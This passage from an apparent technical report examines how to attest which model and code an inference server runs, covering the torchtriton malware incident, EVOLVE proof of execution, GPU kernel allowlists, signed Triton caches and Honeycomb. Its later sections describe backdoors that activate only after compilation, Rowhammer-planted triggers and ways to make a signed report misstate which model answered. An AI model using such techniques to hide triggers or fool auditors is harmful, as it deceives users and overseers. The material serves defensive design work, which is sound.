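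Frameworks use some of these routes legitimately. PyTorch's compiler generates new Python bytecode and GPU code while the program runs, so a verifier can't treat every unfamiliar code object as an attack.

### The torchtriton compromise

A real attack gives some idea of how these measures would perform. On December 31, 2022, PyTorch announced that anyone who had used pip, Python's package installer, to install its nightly (daily test) version on Linux since December 25 might have installed malware. PyTorch distributed a package called `torchtriton` from its own index, but someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip preferred the PyPI version.

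The fake package contained an executable file that ran when a program imported `triton`. It collected environment variables, the contents of the user's SSH folder (which usually holds login keys) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, then sent them out through encrypted DNS queries. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected.

- A *read-only image* built before December 25 would have kept the malware out. An image built during those five days would have included it, and the hardware would have signed the resulting root hash as usual. A key broker that had approved this hash would then have released the model key to a compromised server.
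- *IMA* would have recorded the malware's hash, because Linux executed the file directly. PyTorch published the SHA-256 hash, so an operator with old IMA lists could have searched them for it.
- *AT_EXECVE_CHECK* would probably have let the package through, since pip had installed its files in the normal way.
- *Audit hooks* would have recorded the import of `triton`, which looks normal. Current versions of Python also raise an event when a program starts another through the standard library. The hooks would have missed the theft itself, which took place in a separate process.
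- *Bytecode hashes* would have differed from those of the real package if the code that launched the malware was in Python, as seems likely.
- A *branch trace* of the interpreter would have contained only permitted jumps.

IMA performs best, but only if the operator compared its list with the right hashes. An allowlist made from whatever pip had just installed would have included the malware's hash. The expected hashes have to come from the developer through a separate channel, which is harder for nightly builds because they change every day.

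### Reducing what needs measuring

Most of these difficulties come from how much a typical Python server can do. A designer can avoid many of them by removing abilities the server doesn't need.

1. **Shrink the host program.** Put the web server, logging and administration tools in a separate process or virtual machine, and keep only the code that drives the GPU. Remove plug-ins, unused packages and command shells.
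2. **Freeze it.** Pin every package to a hash from its developer. Compile the bytecode in advance, build a read-only image and keep writable directories off Python's search path. Fix the command line and environment variables and measure them too. Python's `-I` option ignores its own environment variables, and `-S` stops it from automatically processing `.pth` files, which can contain code.
3. **Forbid dynamic code.** Turn on both of Linux's script restrictions and lock them. Store weights in a format that holds only numbers and their descriptions, such as safetensors. Let the program finish its imports and any compilation, then have an audit hook written in C abort every later attempt to compile code or load a module.
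4. **Measure what remains.** Extend a register with the hash of each module as it loads, and once more when the hook begins to refuse new code. The verifier then checks one short list, and any later entry is a reason for alarm.

If the example service loads 5,000 modules and each entry takes 100 bytes, each process produces a half-megabyte list once, compared with 138 TB a day for the full branch trace. The main drawback is the engineering work. Many libraries import modules only when they first need them, so the hook in step 3 will break some programs until someone finds and moves every late import.

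Chantasantitam and colleagues shrink the host program much further in EVOLVE. Their test programs are small models compiled to C, the largest of which takes 29 MB. They run directly on the virtual firmware, without Python or an operating-system kernel. A GPU server can't yet run without a kernel, because NVIDIA's drivers need one.

Once the hook refuses new code, someone who can still monkey-patch the program can only rearrange functions already loaded, but that is enough to make `large` refer to `small`. If the service needs only one model, the simplest defense is to keep the other model's weights and their decryption key off the server.

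## Proving that one operation wrote one output

A server that has to offer both models needs evidence of which one produced each answer. Proof of execution can provide this evidence for small programs. Researchers first developed it for microcontrollers, the simple processors in sensors and appliances. EVOLVE, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, adapts the technique to machine learning in confidential VMs.

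### How it works on a microcontroller

Ordinary attestation can show that the right code is in a device's memory, but not that the device ever ran it. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, filled this gap by adding a small circuit to the processor. Their design, now known as APEX, works like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and names a piece of code and a region of memory for its output.
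2. When the processor reaches the first instruction of that code, the circuit sets a bit called EXEC to 1. No software can write to this bit.
3. The circuit resets EXEC to 0 if an interrupt breaks into the run, if anything changes the code, or if anything else writes to the output. It also watches for devices that write to memory without going through the processor.
4. After the run, the device computes

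$$h = \mathrm{HMAC}(k,\ \text{code} \,\|\, \text{output} \,\|\, \text{settings} \,\|\, \text{EXEC}),$$

where HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute, and the device derives $k$ from its secret key and the nonce.

The code has to run before the hash is computed, because hashing the code and then jumping to it, as an earlier design did, shows only that the code started.

Server processors have no such circuit. The protection around a CVM doesn't help, because it encloses the whole virtual machine, and two models inside it can overwrite each other's output. A provider could run each model in its own CVM, or use a vendor's feature to divide a CVM into compartments. But according to Chantasantitam and colleagues, existing systems of this kind attest the code in each compartment and at most its inputs and outputs, so an auditor still can't tell which code wrote an output.

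### One request through EVOLVE

EVOLVE replaces the circuit with two pieces of software: an extra step in the compiler and a *monitor* in the CVM's virtual firmware.

The extra step works on the intermediate form that LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, produces from source code. It replaces each memory write with a call that passes the destination and the value to the monitor. It does the same for indirect calls, whose targets are computed while the program runs. It skips writes to local variables on the stack and direct calls, whose targets are fixed in the measured code.

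Each model's code gets its own range of addresses, and a library that several models share gets another. The monitor also keeps protected areas for the input, the output and the EXEC flags. The launch measurement covers the firmware, which measures the models' code before running it.

Suppose a customer asks for the model `large` on a server that also holds `small`:

1. The customer sends the choice of model, the input and a nonce.
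2. The monitor stores the input, authorizes `large` and no other operation, and assigns the shared library to it.
3. `large` runs. At each write, the monitor looks up the destination address and the address of the code that made the call, which shows who is writing where.
4. At each indirect call, the monitor looks up the target.
5. When `large` returns, the monitor takes the library back. It places the input, output, flags and nonce in the free field of the TDX report, which Intel's Quoting Enclave then signs.
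6. The customer checks the signature, measurement and nonce, and accepts the output only if all four flags are 1.

| Flag | Starts at | Changes when |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | The monitor starts a valid request |
| Finish | 0 | The operation returns |
| Writes | 1 | The program tries to write to the input, the monitor or the flags, or code outside the authorized operation writes to the output |
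| Calls | 1 | An indirect call goes to another operation, to a library that no operation holds, or into the monitor other than through its entry points |

If an attacker corrupts a pointer in `large` so that it calls `small`, the call goes ahead but the calls flag drops to 0. A dishonest operator could instead change the customer's request from `large` to `small` before it reaches the CVM. The recorded input includes the choice of model, so the customer would see the change.

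A language model's prompt and answer wouldn't fit in the report's 64-byte field, so the field would have to hold hashes of them. *PAL\*M*, an earlier system from the same group for attesting large models, does this.

EVOLVE needs no hardware beyond what CVMs already offer. It relies on the processor or compiler to keep data from running as code, keep code read-only, protect return addresses and restrict indirect calls to the starts of functions. AMD's and Arm's platforms offer equivalents, but the prototype runs only on Intel TDX.

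### What the formal proofs cover

Chantasantitam and colleagues wrote the monitor's decisions in F\*, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about code. They proved that each decision function meets its specification for every valid input. For example, the function that tests whether an address $a$ is in a protected area returns true if and only if

$$\exists\, j < n:\ \text{start}_j \le a < \text{end}_j.$$

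Other proofs show that a request passes only if all four flags equal exactly 1, and that the code that fills in the report never changes a failed flag to a passing one.

The proofs cover only these functions. An unverified layer written in Rust gathers the addresses, calls the functions and acts on their results. The paper describes this layer's behavior in two ways. The monitor blocks a write to the output from the wrong code in the main text, but lets it proceed in the step-by-step protocol. The writes flag drops to 0 in both versions, so a customer would reject the output, but the proofs can't show which description is right.

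The range test also checks only one address. An 8-byte write that begins 4 bytes before a protected area would pass the test and still change the area's first 4 bytes. The unverified layer could prevent this by testing both ends of the write or leaving gaps between areas. Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a related system, has the same problem at the edges of its sandboxes. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) explain in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* that LFI surrounds each sandbox with unmapped memory, so any access that crosses a sandbox's edge stops the program.

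Nobody has to trust LFI's compiler, because a small checker examines the finished machine code and rejects anything that could write outside its sandbox. Sotoudeh and Yedidia proved this checker correct by testing every instruction it accepts, which took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine, but LFI's runtime remains unverified. An EVOLVE customer has to trust that someone applied the extra compiler step to the program whose hash they accept. The customer could check this by rebuilding the program from source, but a checker like LFI's would also work when the provider keeps the source secret.

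### What EVOLVE costs

The evaluation used decision trees and small neural networks, trained on five public datasets. Each came in a small and a large version. The largest model, a collection of 246 trees, took up 29 MB, and the largest neural network took up about 8 MB.

| Average slowdown | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 1.07 times | 2.13 times |
| Model alone | 1.50 to 2.78 times for most | 1.19 to 6.95 times |

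The first row gives averages and the second gives ranges across models. The whole-request slowdowns are smaller because they include about 0.02 milliseconds for obtaining the hardware report, which takes the same time with or without EVOLVE. Most trees finish in a few microseconds, so the report accounts for most of the request time. If a server signed one report for many requests, its slowdowns would be closer to those in the second row.

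Each monitored write takes about 0.5 microseconds, whatever the model. An indirect call takes 0.82 microseconds with two operations on the server and 2.93 with ten. Monitoring slows trees little because they make few writes. Among the networks, those for the speech dataset ISOLET slowed down least because they do hundreds of multiplications for each value they store.

### Scaling up to a language model

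A 70-billion-parameter Llama model passes on a vector of 8,192 values from each of its 80 layers. If the program stores each value singly, and only these, the monitor has to check

$$80 \times 8{,}192 = 655{,}360$$

writes per token, which takes about 0.33 seconds.

The delay from checking might be tolerable on a CPU. A server processor that reads 300 GB of memory a second needs almost half a second to read the model's 140 GB of weights, so checking would make each token take about 1.7 times as long. But the example service has only 20 milliseconds for each step, and checking its 500 million tokens a day at this rate would occupy about 1,900 processor cores.

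The true number of writes would be higher because each layer also stores several intermediate vectors, some longer than 8,192 values. Even EVOLVE's small networks write more than once per value. The large ISOLET network has 1,240 neurons, and its extra 1.864 milliseconds correspond to about three writes per neuron.

Vector stores, which write many neighboring values with one instruction, would reduce the overhead. The widest on current server processors write 512 bits. The estimates below assume that checking a wide write takes no longer than checking a narrow one.

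| How the program stores the vectors | Checks per token | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| One value at a time | 655,360 | 0.33 seconds |
| 16 values at a time (32 bits each) | 40,960 | 20 milliseconds |
| 32 values at a time (16 bits each) | 20,480 | 10 milliseconds |
| One check for each whole vector | 80 | 0.04 milliseconds |

Whether the program has any vector stores depends on when EVOLVE's compiler step runs. By default, LLVM merges neighboring operations into vector operations, but it cannot do so in loops that contain certain function calls, probably including calls to the monitor. Running EVOLVE's step first could therefore leave the program with single stores and slower arithmetic. A designer should run the step after LLVM has formed the vectors. The last row of the table would need a further change, so that the monitor approves a whole destination range before the loop begins.

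At the prototype's 2.0 GHz, 0.5 microseconds is about 1,000 processor cycles, which is a lot for a few comparisons. *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) describes a much faster check, which needs no call because it adds an instruction before a write to force the address into the sandbox. The paper reports that confining writes this way slowed a standard set of CPU benchmarks by 1.6% on Arm processors and 5.5% on x86-64, the type that Intel and AMD make.

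LFI confines writes but doesn't record which code made them, so it isn't a direct replacement. A designer could still get a similar guarantee by running each model in its own sandbox with its output area inside, so that no other sandboxed model can write there. LLVM's documentation describes a mode in which sandboxed code can read outside its sandbox but not write there. In that mode, the weights could stay outside, where the model can read them but not change them. This would also avoid the 4 GB limit on sandbox size, which is far too small for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model.

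### Why it doesn't yet work for the example service

The example service's GPU drivers need an operating-system kernel, so EVOLVE would also have to monitor the kernel's writes, which would add high overhead. The kernel also controls the page tables, which map addresses to physical memory, so fixed address ranges would no longer keep the models apart. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

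The EVOLVE paper also states that EVOLVE can't detect writes made on the GPU. In the example service, nearly all the arithmetic happens on the GPU, and the CPU only copies out the result. EVOLVE could show that `large` copied the scores for the next token into the output area, but another GPU kernel might have overwritten those scores before the copy. APEX's circuit detects writes from other devices because it monitors the memory itself, whereas EVOLVE's compiler can only add checks to the code it compiles.

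The monitor identifies operations by the address of their machine code, which works poorly for Python. If `large` and `small` were Python functions, they would share nearly all of their machine code, so the writes flag would be little help in telling which one ran. Many numerical libraries also contain hand-written assembly, which doesn't pass through LLVM's intermediate form, and a JIT compiler adds code after the extra step has finished. LFI handles assembly by making its changes at the end of compilation.

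EVOLVE could still protect a small part of the service, such as a classifier on the CPU that decides which model gets each request. The classifier would need a separate CVM without a kernel, but its models would be about the size of those in the evaluation.

### Errors that leave all four flags at 1

The flags show that the authorized code wrote the output, but the output can still be wrong. For example, a malformed request could exploit a bug in `large` and make it store a false answer in the correct location. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude such bugs from APEX's guarantee because the verifier knows the code and can test it in advance. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) adds that APEX alone does not protect against control-flow attacks. EVOLVE does somewhat better because it checks indirect calls, but it accepts a call to the wrong function if that function belongs to the same model.

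The exemption for local variables might be another gap. Chantasantitam and colleagues reason that a pointer to a stack variable can't reach the protected areas, because the stack occupies separate addresses. That holds as long as the program writes only within the variable. If the exemption covers arrays, a program that doesn't check an index could write far past the end of an array, possibly into the output area, without calling the monitor.

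The weights aren't in a protected area either, so unless they sit in read-only memory, a stray write can change them without affecting any flag. Protecting them would be easy and would probably add little running time, since the time per write didn't rise steadily as the researchers added operations.

It would not stop Rowhammer, which changes memory at an address without writing to it. *ROBBIN* (2026) uses Rowhammer during inference to plant a backdoor, so that the model answers normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes a cruder attack that disrupts a network by flipping the signs of a few weights, chosen without training data. A CVM's memory encryption makes such precise changes harder, because flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a whole block.

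EVOLVE also doesn't check reads, which may be its most serious gap for a customer who wants to know which model answered. In the neural network tests, both models used the same library, which received the weights as data. Suppose an attacker changes the pointer that `large` gives the library so that it points to the weights of `small`. The library belongs to `large` for the whole request, so its writes to the output are allowed. All four flags stay at 1, and the customer gets an answer computed from the weights of `small`, along with a signed report that `large` ran.

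Checking every read would add far more overhead than checking every write, because a neural network reads thousands of weights for each value it stores. The monitor could instead make only the authorized model's weights readable before each request, which would add less overhead because it takes one change to the page tables per request. An attempt to read the other model's weights would then stop the program before it produced an answer.

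## Allowlisting compiled graphs and GPU kernels

EVOLVE can't monitor the GPU, but a designer can restrict the GPU to code approved in advance. The operator or an auditor hashes every GPU kernel the service needs, and the server loads only kernels that match those hashes. This would support claim 2, that the server launched only approved GPU kernels. JIT compilation makes this difficult because the compiler may generate different kernels the next time it runs.

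### From a PyTorch model to machine code

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, turns a model into GPU code in four stages:

1. **Graph capture.** PyTorch follows the model's Python code and records its operations as a graph. It also records *guards*, which are conditions the graph depends on, such as the shape of the input or the value of a Python variable. If a guard fails on a later call, PyTorch compiles again.
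2. **Optimization.** A component called Inductor merges operations and writes new source code. Most of this is GPU kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming, plus a wrapper program that launches them in order. For large matrix multiplications, Inductor often calls a ready-made library instead.
3. **Compilation.** Triton compiles each GPU kernel to a binary, which on NVIDIA hardware is called a cubin.
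4. **Loading.** The driver copies the binary to the GPU. Some programs supply PTX, NVIDIA's portable intermediate code, and the driver then translates it to machine code itself.

| Stage | What a verifier could hash | What the hash would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Graph capture | The graph and its guards | Python code that PyTorch couldn't capture; all the code generated later |
| Optimization | The Triton source and the wrapper | Library routines; the compiler's own changes |
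| Compilation | The GPU binaries | The order of launches and their settings |
| Loading | The machine code in GPU memory | The same, and no ordinary file holds this code if the driver translated it |

None of these hashes normally identifies the model, because the compiled code receives the weights as inputs.

Ulgen's *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile* lists what PyTorch saves from these stages to avoid repeating them: graphs, Triton's output (including cubin files), decisions about which input sizes may vary, and the results of speed tests. A verifier can hash any of these files, but the binaries are the most useful because a hash of anything earlier leaves the verifier trusting the rest of the compiler.

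### XLA and TensorRT

XLA, the compiler behind Google's JAX framework, similarly takes a graph in a standard format called StableHLO, rewrites it, and produces an executable that contains the GPU code. JAX compiles a separate executable for each combination of input shapes, so each executable needs its own hash. The weights are usually inputs here too.

TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for running trained models, is easier to measure because it produces one file, called an *engine*, that holds the selected GPU kernels, their order and usually the weights. One hash can therefore cover both the code and the model. However, a program can replace the weights of some engines after loading them (refitting), which doesn't change the file's hash. Engines built to work across TensorRT versions can also contain CPU code, which TensorRT loads only if the program explicitly allows it.

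The hashes that compilers already compute are poor substitutes for measurements. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* describes how its TensorRT interface finds a saved engine by hashing the graph's operations and layer settings. The hash deliberately excludes the weights so that an operator can reuse an engine after updating a model. A verifier who relied on this hash couldn't distinguish a model from a copy retrained to ignore its safety rules.

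### Why one model gives many binaries

Input shapes are one cause. By default, torch.compile first compiles for the exact size of the first input. When a different size arrives, it compiles again and treats the dimension that changed as variable. The binaries on a server can therefore depend on the order in which requests of different sizes arrived.

The compiled code also depends on the GPU type and software versions, since each GPU generation has its own machine code and each compiler release optimizes differently. PyTorch reuses saved compilation results only when the GPU and the versions of PyTorch and Triton are the same.

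*Autotuning* is harder to control. Inductor generates several versions of a GPU kernel, times them and keeps the fastest. If two versions are almost equally fast, a small change in temperature or background load can change which one it keeps, so two identical servers can end up with different code for the same model. XLA and TensorRT also select code by timing it.

The driver is another source of variation, because a new driver can compile the same PTX into different machine code even though the hash of every file that came with the model is unchanged.

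### Making builds repeatable

A verifier may want to rebuild the GPU code from source and get the same hash, as CENSUS did with Intel's Quoting Enclave. The operator may only need every server to load the same files, which is much easier. In PyTorch, a program can call `save_cache_artifacts()` after compiling and running a model, and another machine can load the result with `load_cache_artifacts()`.

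To rebuild the code, the verifier has to hold constant everything that can vary between builds. Ulgen and Larsen explain in *Compile Time Caching Configuration* that PyTorch reuses a compiled graph only when the graph, input shapes and configuration are the same. Reusing saved autotuning results also removes the most unpredictable cause of variation. XLA can write these results to a file and read them in a later build, and TensorRT has an equivalent *timing cache*. Neither PyTorch guide guarantees that a rebuild will match byte for byte, so a designer should test for this before relying on it.

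Engineers built these caches for speed, and their checks catch accidental mismatches but not tampering. PyTorch keeps its cache files in the system's temporary directory by default, where any program running as the same user can change them. It can also share compiled graphs between machines through a Redis database. When PyTorch finds an entry there, it copies the entry to the local disk and uses the copy from then on, so a bad entry can remain on a server after someone cleans the database. PyTorch stores compiled graphs as pickle files, so a tampered entry could run code in the Python process as well as on the GPU.

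Setting `TORCHINDUCTOR_FORCE_DISABLE_CACHES` to 1 turns off Inductor's caches. That would remove the risk from bad cache entries, but the server would compile and time everything again at each start, and the hashes could change.

### How long the list would be

The example service launches 1,500 GPU kernels on each GPU per step, but most are repeats. A model with 80 identical layers runs the same code 80 times, launching about 19 kernels each time. We assume 20 distinct GPU kernels for a layer and 10 for the rest of the model. We also assume the service pads its inputs to 16 batch sizes and 16 prompt lengths.

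| Example service | Allowlist entries |
|---|---|
| One input size | 30 |
| All 32 sizes | 960 |
| Two types of GPU | 1,920 |
| Old and new compiler versions during an upgrade | 3,840 |

This is probably an overestimate, because many GPU kernels work for several sizes. At 100 bytes per entry, the list would take 384 KB.

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the number of distinct GPU kernels used by some smaller programs. Running BERT, a 12-layer language model, took 14, and training NanoGPT took 67. (The paper also gives 73 for NanoGPT, but only 67 fits its total.) Thirty distinct kernels is therefore a plausible figure for one input size.

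Padding keeps the list short. If the service compiled separate code for every batch size up to 256 and every prompt length up to 4,096, the last row would grow to about 520,000 entries. A verifier could easily store the 52 MB of hashes, but the operator would struggle to test that many GPU kernels.

The list would also grow if it included every GPU kernel in NVIDIA's libraries, which contain far more kernels than a single service uses. A longer list gives an attacker more genuine code to substitute for the code that should run.

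### Closing the set of GPU kernels

The steps below would give a server a fixed set of GPU code. They extend the frozen Python program described earlier.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the GPU type, driver, compiler versions and input sizes.
2. **Compile ahead of time** on a machine with the same type of GPU. Produce machine code for that exact GPU instead of PTX, and save the autotuning results. PyTorch's AOTInductor can package a compiled model so that the server doesn't need torch.compile at all.
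3. **Test the compiled version** with the weights it will use.
4. **Sign the result.** The signed list should pair the hash of each compiled model with the hash of its weights.
5. **Load it read-only.** Put the files in the measured disk image, point every cache directory there and turn off the Redis caches.
6. **Refuse unknown shapes.** PyTorch has a setting, `fail_on_recompile`, that raises an error when an input would need new code.
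7. **Disable JIT compilation.** Leave Triton's compiler and other build tools out of the image where possible. Set `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT` to 1, which makes the driver reject code that it would have to translate from PTX.

If the image contains all the compiled files, its root hash covers them, and the verifier needs only that hash. Separate hashes for each GPU kernel become useful when something also checks them at launch.

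The main drawback is that the server will sometimes not run, whereas engineers usually want it to keep running. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026), for example, describes a tool that packages compiled GPU kernels as container images. It favors saved JIT output over ahead-of-time compilation because a server without a suitable package can still compile its own code. For attestation, the verifier needs to rule out a server compiling its own code without reporting it.

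Compiling in advance also makes servers start faster, and operators could adopt most of the procedure for that reason alone. In Red Hat's demonstration, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started in 62 seconds with a saved cache and 112 seconds without one. Jooho Lee, an engineer at Red Hat, reports in a talk description that a similar approach made new model servers ready 30% to 70% sooner.

### Red Hat's signed Triton cache

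Triton looks for a saved GPU kernel before it compiles one. It compares the function's name, types and arguments with those of the saved version, but does not check whether anyone has altered the file. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes an extension that adds this check. Red Hat presents the extension as work in progress, not a supported product.

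The workflow has four steps:

1. Run the program at small scale, so that Triton compiles its GPU kernels and saves them.
2. Test the saved files.
3. Copy them to a new directory and sign them with a private key. The copying has to come first, because one of the files lists the locations of the others and moving them would invalidate its signature. This is also why the extension can't sign code as Triton compiles it.
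4. Point Triton at the new directory and give it the public key.

In the demonstration, a simple vector addition compiled to seven files, only one of which was the GPU binary. Triton used the signed copy without recompiling the code. The engineers then overwrote part of another file, the assembly code, with random data, and the next run stopped with an invalid signature error.

The extension has several gaps, and Red Hat describes the most important ones openly.

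PyTorch and vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, use Triton but load compiled code through their own caches. The extension checks the code only when they first call Triton. After that, they load it from their own caches, where the extension can't check it. This would affect most language model services.

In the example configuration, if Triton doesn't find a GPU kernel in the signed directory, it JIT-compiles one and saves it in the ordinary unsigned cache. An attacker who can't forge a signature could trigger this compilation by deleting the signed entry or requesting a GPU kernel that was never there. Changing `fallback` from true to false should prevent this.

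A Triton extension can choose which files to load but can't load them itself. It checks the signatures and returns the file names, then separate generated CPU code opens the files. An attacker with write access could replace a file after the check but before it is opened. The signed directory in the demonstration also doesn't include the generated code that loads the files.

**Environment variables turn it on.** Someone who can change the program's startup settings can remove the extension or substitute another public key.

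A read-only disk image would close most of these gaps, since it can hold the PyTorch and vLLM caches and the loading code along with the GPU kernels. Red Hat suggests combining signatures with read-only images. The packaging tool from *Skip the JITters* can store vLLM's cache in a signed container image. But checking the image's signature at download does not protect the files if the server then extracts them to a writable directory.

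A signature check protects the server locally, but a remote verifier can rely on it only if the attested measurements also cover the checking code, its configuration and the public key. Signatures also remain valid after the developer finds a bug in an old GPU kernel, until someone changes the key or adds a list of revoked files.

### Checking what the code can do

Honeycomb, built by Mai and colleagues, analyzes each GPU kernel's machine code before loading it and accepts the kernel only if it can prove that every memory access stays within permitted areas. Nobody has to know the kernel's hash in advance, so this could work for JIT-compiled code.

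The analysis expresses the address of each memory access as a formula and computes its possible range. The paper's example is a GPU kernel that fills an array with one value. It runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes. Thread $l$ of block $g$ writes to

$$\text{address} = \text{base} + 4\,(256g + l), \qquad 0 \le g < 128,\quad 0 \le l < 256.$$

The largest offset is $4 \times 32{,}767 = 131{,}068$ bytes, so the write is safe if `base` is at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the permitted area, which leaves room for the last four-byte value. Honeycomb can't check this *precondition* when it loads the code because `base` isn't available yet, so it checks the actual arguments at each launch.

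Honeycomb puts a GPU kernel's code and arguments in memory that the kernel can't write to. It also requires every branch to go to a valid instruction and rejects branches whose targets the kernel computes at run time. Together, these rules block most of the memory attacks that Guo and colleagues demonstrated on NVIDIA GPUs.

The application runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), where a small monitor controls its GPU kernel launches. The GPU and its driver sit in a separate VM under a second monitor. The user doesn't have to trust the compiler, the driver or Linux. Mai and colleagues count about 83,000 lines of trusted code, compared with about 1.5 million for Linux and its GPU driver.

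| Program | GPU kernels | Checks added by hand | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, running the model | 14 | 0 | 2% |
| NanoGPT, training | 67 | 44 | 0% |

The checks added by hand are for accesses the analysis can't bound, such as `a[b[i]]`, where one array holds positions in another. NanoGPT needs them for sorting, which takes less than 0.02% of its running time. Across all 23 test programs, running time ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on an ordinary system.

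Analyzing all of NanoGPT's GPU kernels took 162 milliseconds, or about 2.4 milliseconds each. At that rate, analyzing the example service's 960 kernels at startup would take 2.3 seconds, which is negligible.

Kernel launches would be a bigger problem. Honeycomb added about 8 microseconds to each one, almost all of it to confirm that the code had passed validation, while checking the preconditions took only 0.04 microseconds. With 1,500 launches, this would add 12 milliseconds to a step that has only 20 milliseconds to finish. BERT and NanoGPT spend most of their time in long matrix multiplications, which hide the delay, but a service that generates one token at a time launches many short GPU kernels, which hide less of it.

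Language model services would probably also need more manual checks than these results suggest, because programs like vLLM use the `a[b[i]]` pattern in one of their busiest parts. They store their record of the conversation so far in scattered blocks of memory and look up each block's position in a table.

The prototype ran only on the AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer GPU. It assumes that nobody can read or alter the GPU's memory, and that a protected path connects the GPU to the CPU. The researchers had not yet turned on hardware protection for the virtual machine that holds the GPU. An NVIDIA version would need to interpret machine code that NVIDIA only partly documents. The researchers found it hard to make PyTorch use the validated code, and eventually changed the GPU's runtime library instead.

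Honeycomb proves where a GPU kernel can write, but not what it computes, so a kernel that wrote random numbers to an allowed location would pass. For claim 2, Honeycomb is therefore best used with an allowlist, which identifies the code, while Honeycomb's analysis limits the damage from bugs in it.

### What an approved hash means

A hash on an allowlist shows that someone approved the file. If the approval was based on tests of the original model, it may not apply to the compiled one, because even a bug-free compiler can change a model's answers.

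Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, define three standards for a compiled model $C$ and its original $M$, where each returns a score for every possible answer:

- *Semantic equivalence*: $M(x) = C(x)$ for every input $x$.
- *Decision equivalence*: the highest score belongs to the same answer for every input.
- *Observable decision equivalence*: the same, but only for the inputs that someone tested.

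In one experiment, three image classifiers were compiled with torch.compile and two other compilers, on a CPU and a GPU. In all 18 combinations the scores changed, but by less than about a millionth of a typical score. They changed because the compilers had reordered the arithmetic, which affects rounding. The compilers therefore failed the strictest standard, but they met the weakest because the chosen answer stayed the same for all 100 inputs tested in each combination.

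Tiny differences can change a model's answer when two answers have almost equal scores. Chen and colleagues searched for inputs that produce such near-ties in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 31 of the models, they found patterns that could change the answer after compilation. Nobody had planted these patterns, but because the search deliberately targeted near-ties, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

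The more serious risk is that a model's creator exploits the differences on purpose. The same researchers built six models that behaved normally before compilation and passed four backdoor detectors. Once compiled with an unmodified compiler, the models always gave the attacker's chosen answer to inputs containing a secret trigger.

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this to language models with up to 3 billion parameters. With torch.compile's standard settings, the trigger worked about 90% of the time on average, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 100%. The disguise was imperfect, since the trigger also changed the answer before compilation in about 7% of cases. Neither paper tested a model close in size to the one in the example service.

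The attacker in these experiments supplies the weights and never accesses the server. Every hash would match, because the operator intended to use these weights, this compiler and these GPU kernels. The attack is a serious risk for an operator who downloaded its weights, but a minor one for an operator who trained its own model. It also matters to an auditor checking claim 4 on behalf of the public, since a dishonest developer could submit the uncompiled model for a safety evaluation and serve the compiled one.

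The auditor can reduce this risk by evaluating the compiled model on the same type of GPU, then approving the hashes of the weights and GPU code as a pair. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the optimized model's outputs with those of the configuration that was tested. They also report that a little extra training on clean data is an effective defense, although it produces new weights that must be evaluated again. None of this would catch a trigger that works in both versions and that no test includes.

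### Proving that compilation changed nothing

A proof would be better than a test because it would cover every input. Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. TASO, a research tool for optimizing model graphs, uses a theorem prover to check the rewrite rules it applies. TensorRight does the same for many of XLA's rules, with proofs that hold for inputs of any size.

For attestation, these proofs have two limitations. They apply to changes in the graph, so the verifier must still trust the later stages that turn the graph into machine code. They also generally treat numbers as exact, while GPUs round them. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a compiler simplified

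$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \quad\text{to}\quad 0.1x + 0.2.$$

In exact arithmetic the two expressions are equal, so a prover would correctly accept the change. On a real computer they can differ in the last digit, and the attacks exploit this kind of difference.

A proof that accounts for rounding would have to show that the error in every score stays below some bound $\varepsilon$. The compiled model would then give the same answer as the original whenever the original's best score exceeded the next one by more than $2\varepsilon$, since each score could move by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof would not guarantee the same answer for closer scores, and a malicious developer could train the model to produce close scores when it receives the trigger.

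Another option is to make the compiled version the official model. If the developer trains, evaluates and serves the model with the same GPU code, nobody needs to prove that the compiled version matches an uncompiled original. But each new GPU type, driver or compiler version would then create a new official model that needs its own safety evaluation.

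## Tracing kernel launches and branches inside the GPU

An allowlist limits which GPU kernels a server can load. Claims 2 and 3 concern what the server does with those kernels, so proving them requires records made while the service runs. Recording launches adds little overhead if the service uses CUDA graphs. Recording branches inside the GPU isn't yet practical for a large model because it slows the GPU too much and produces too much data.

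### Where to record a launch

Security tools often monitor a program through its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open files or send data. This method misses most GPU work. According to Edera's *GPU Runtime Security*, Linux receives only one request to the GPU driver for each launch, with no details of the job. Edera sells a competing approach to security, but even its account may overstate what Linux can observe. Gu and colleagues describe one of the GPU's security processors as directly accessible to NVIDIA's user-mode driver, the closed part that runs inside the application's process. Some commands may therefore reach the GPU without a system call.

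The CUDA library is a better place for a recorder. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains that Nsight Compute, a tool for finding slow GPU code, inserts libraries into the application's process and intercepts the application's communication with the user-mode driver. A recorder placed there can read each GPU kernel's code, launch settings and arguments. But anyone who hijacks the process can alter the recorder or call the driver without going through it, a weakness shared by Python's audit hooks.

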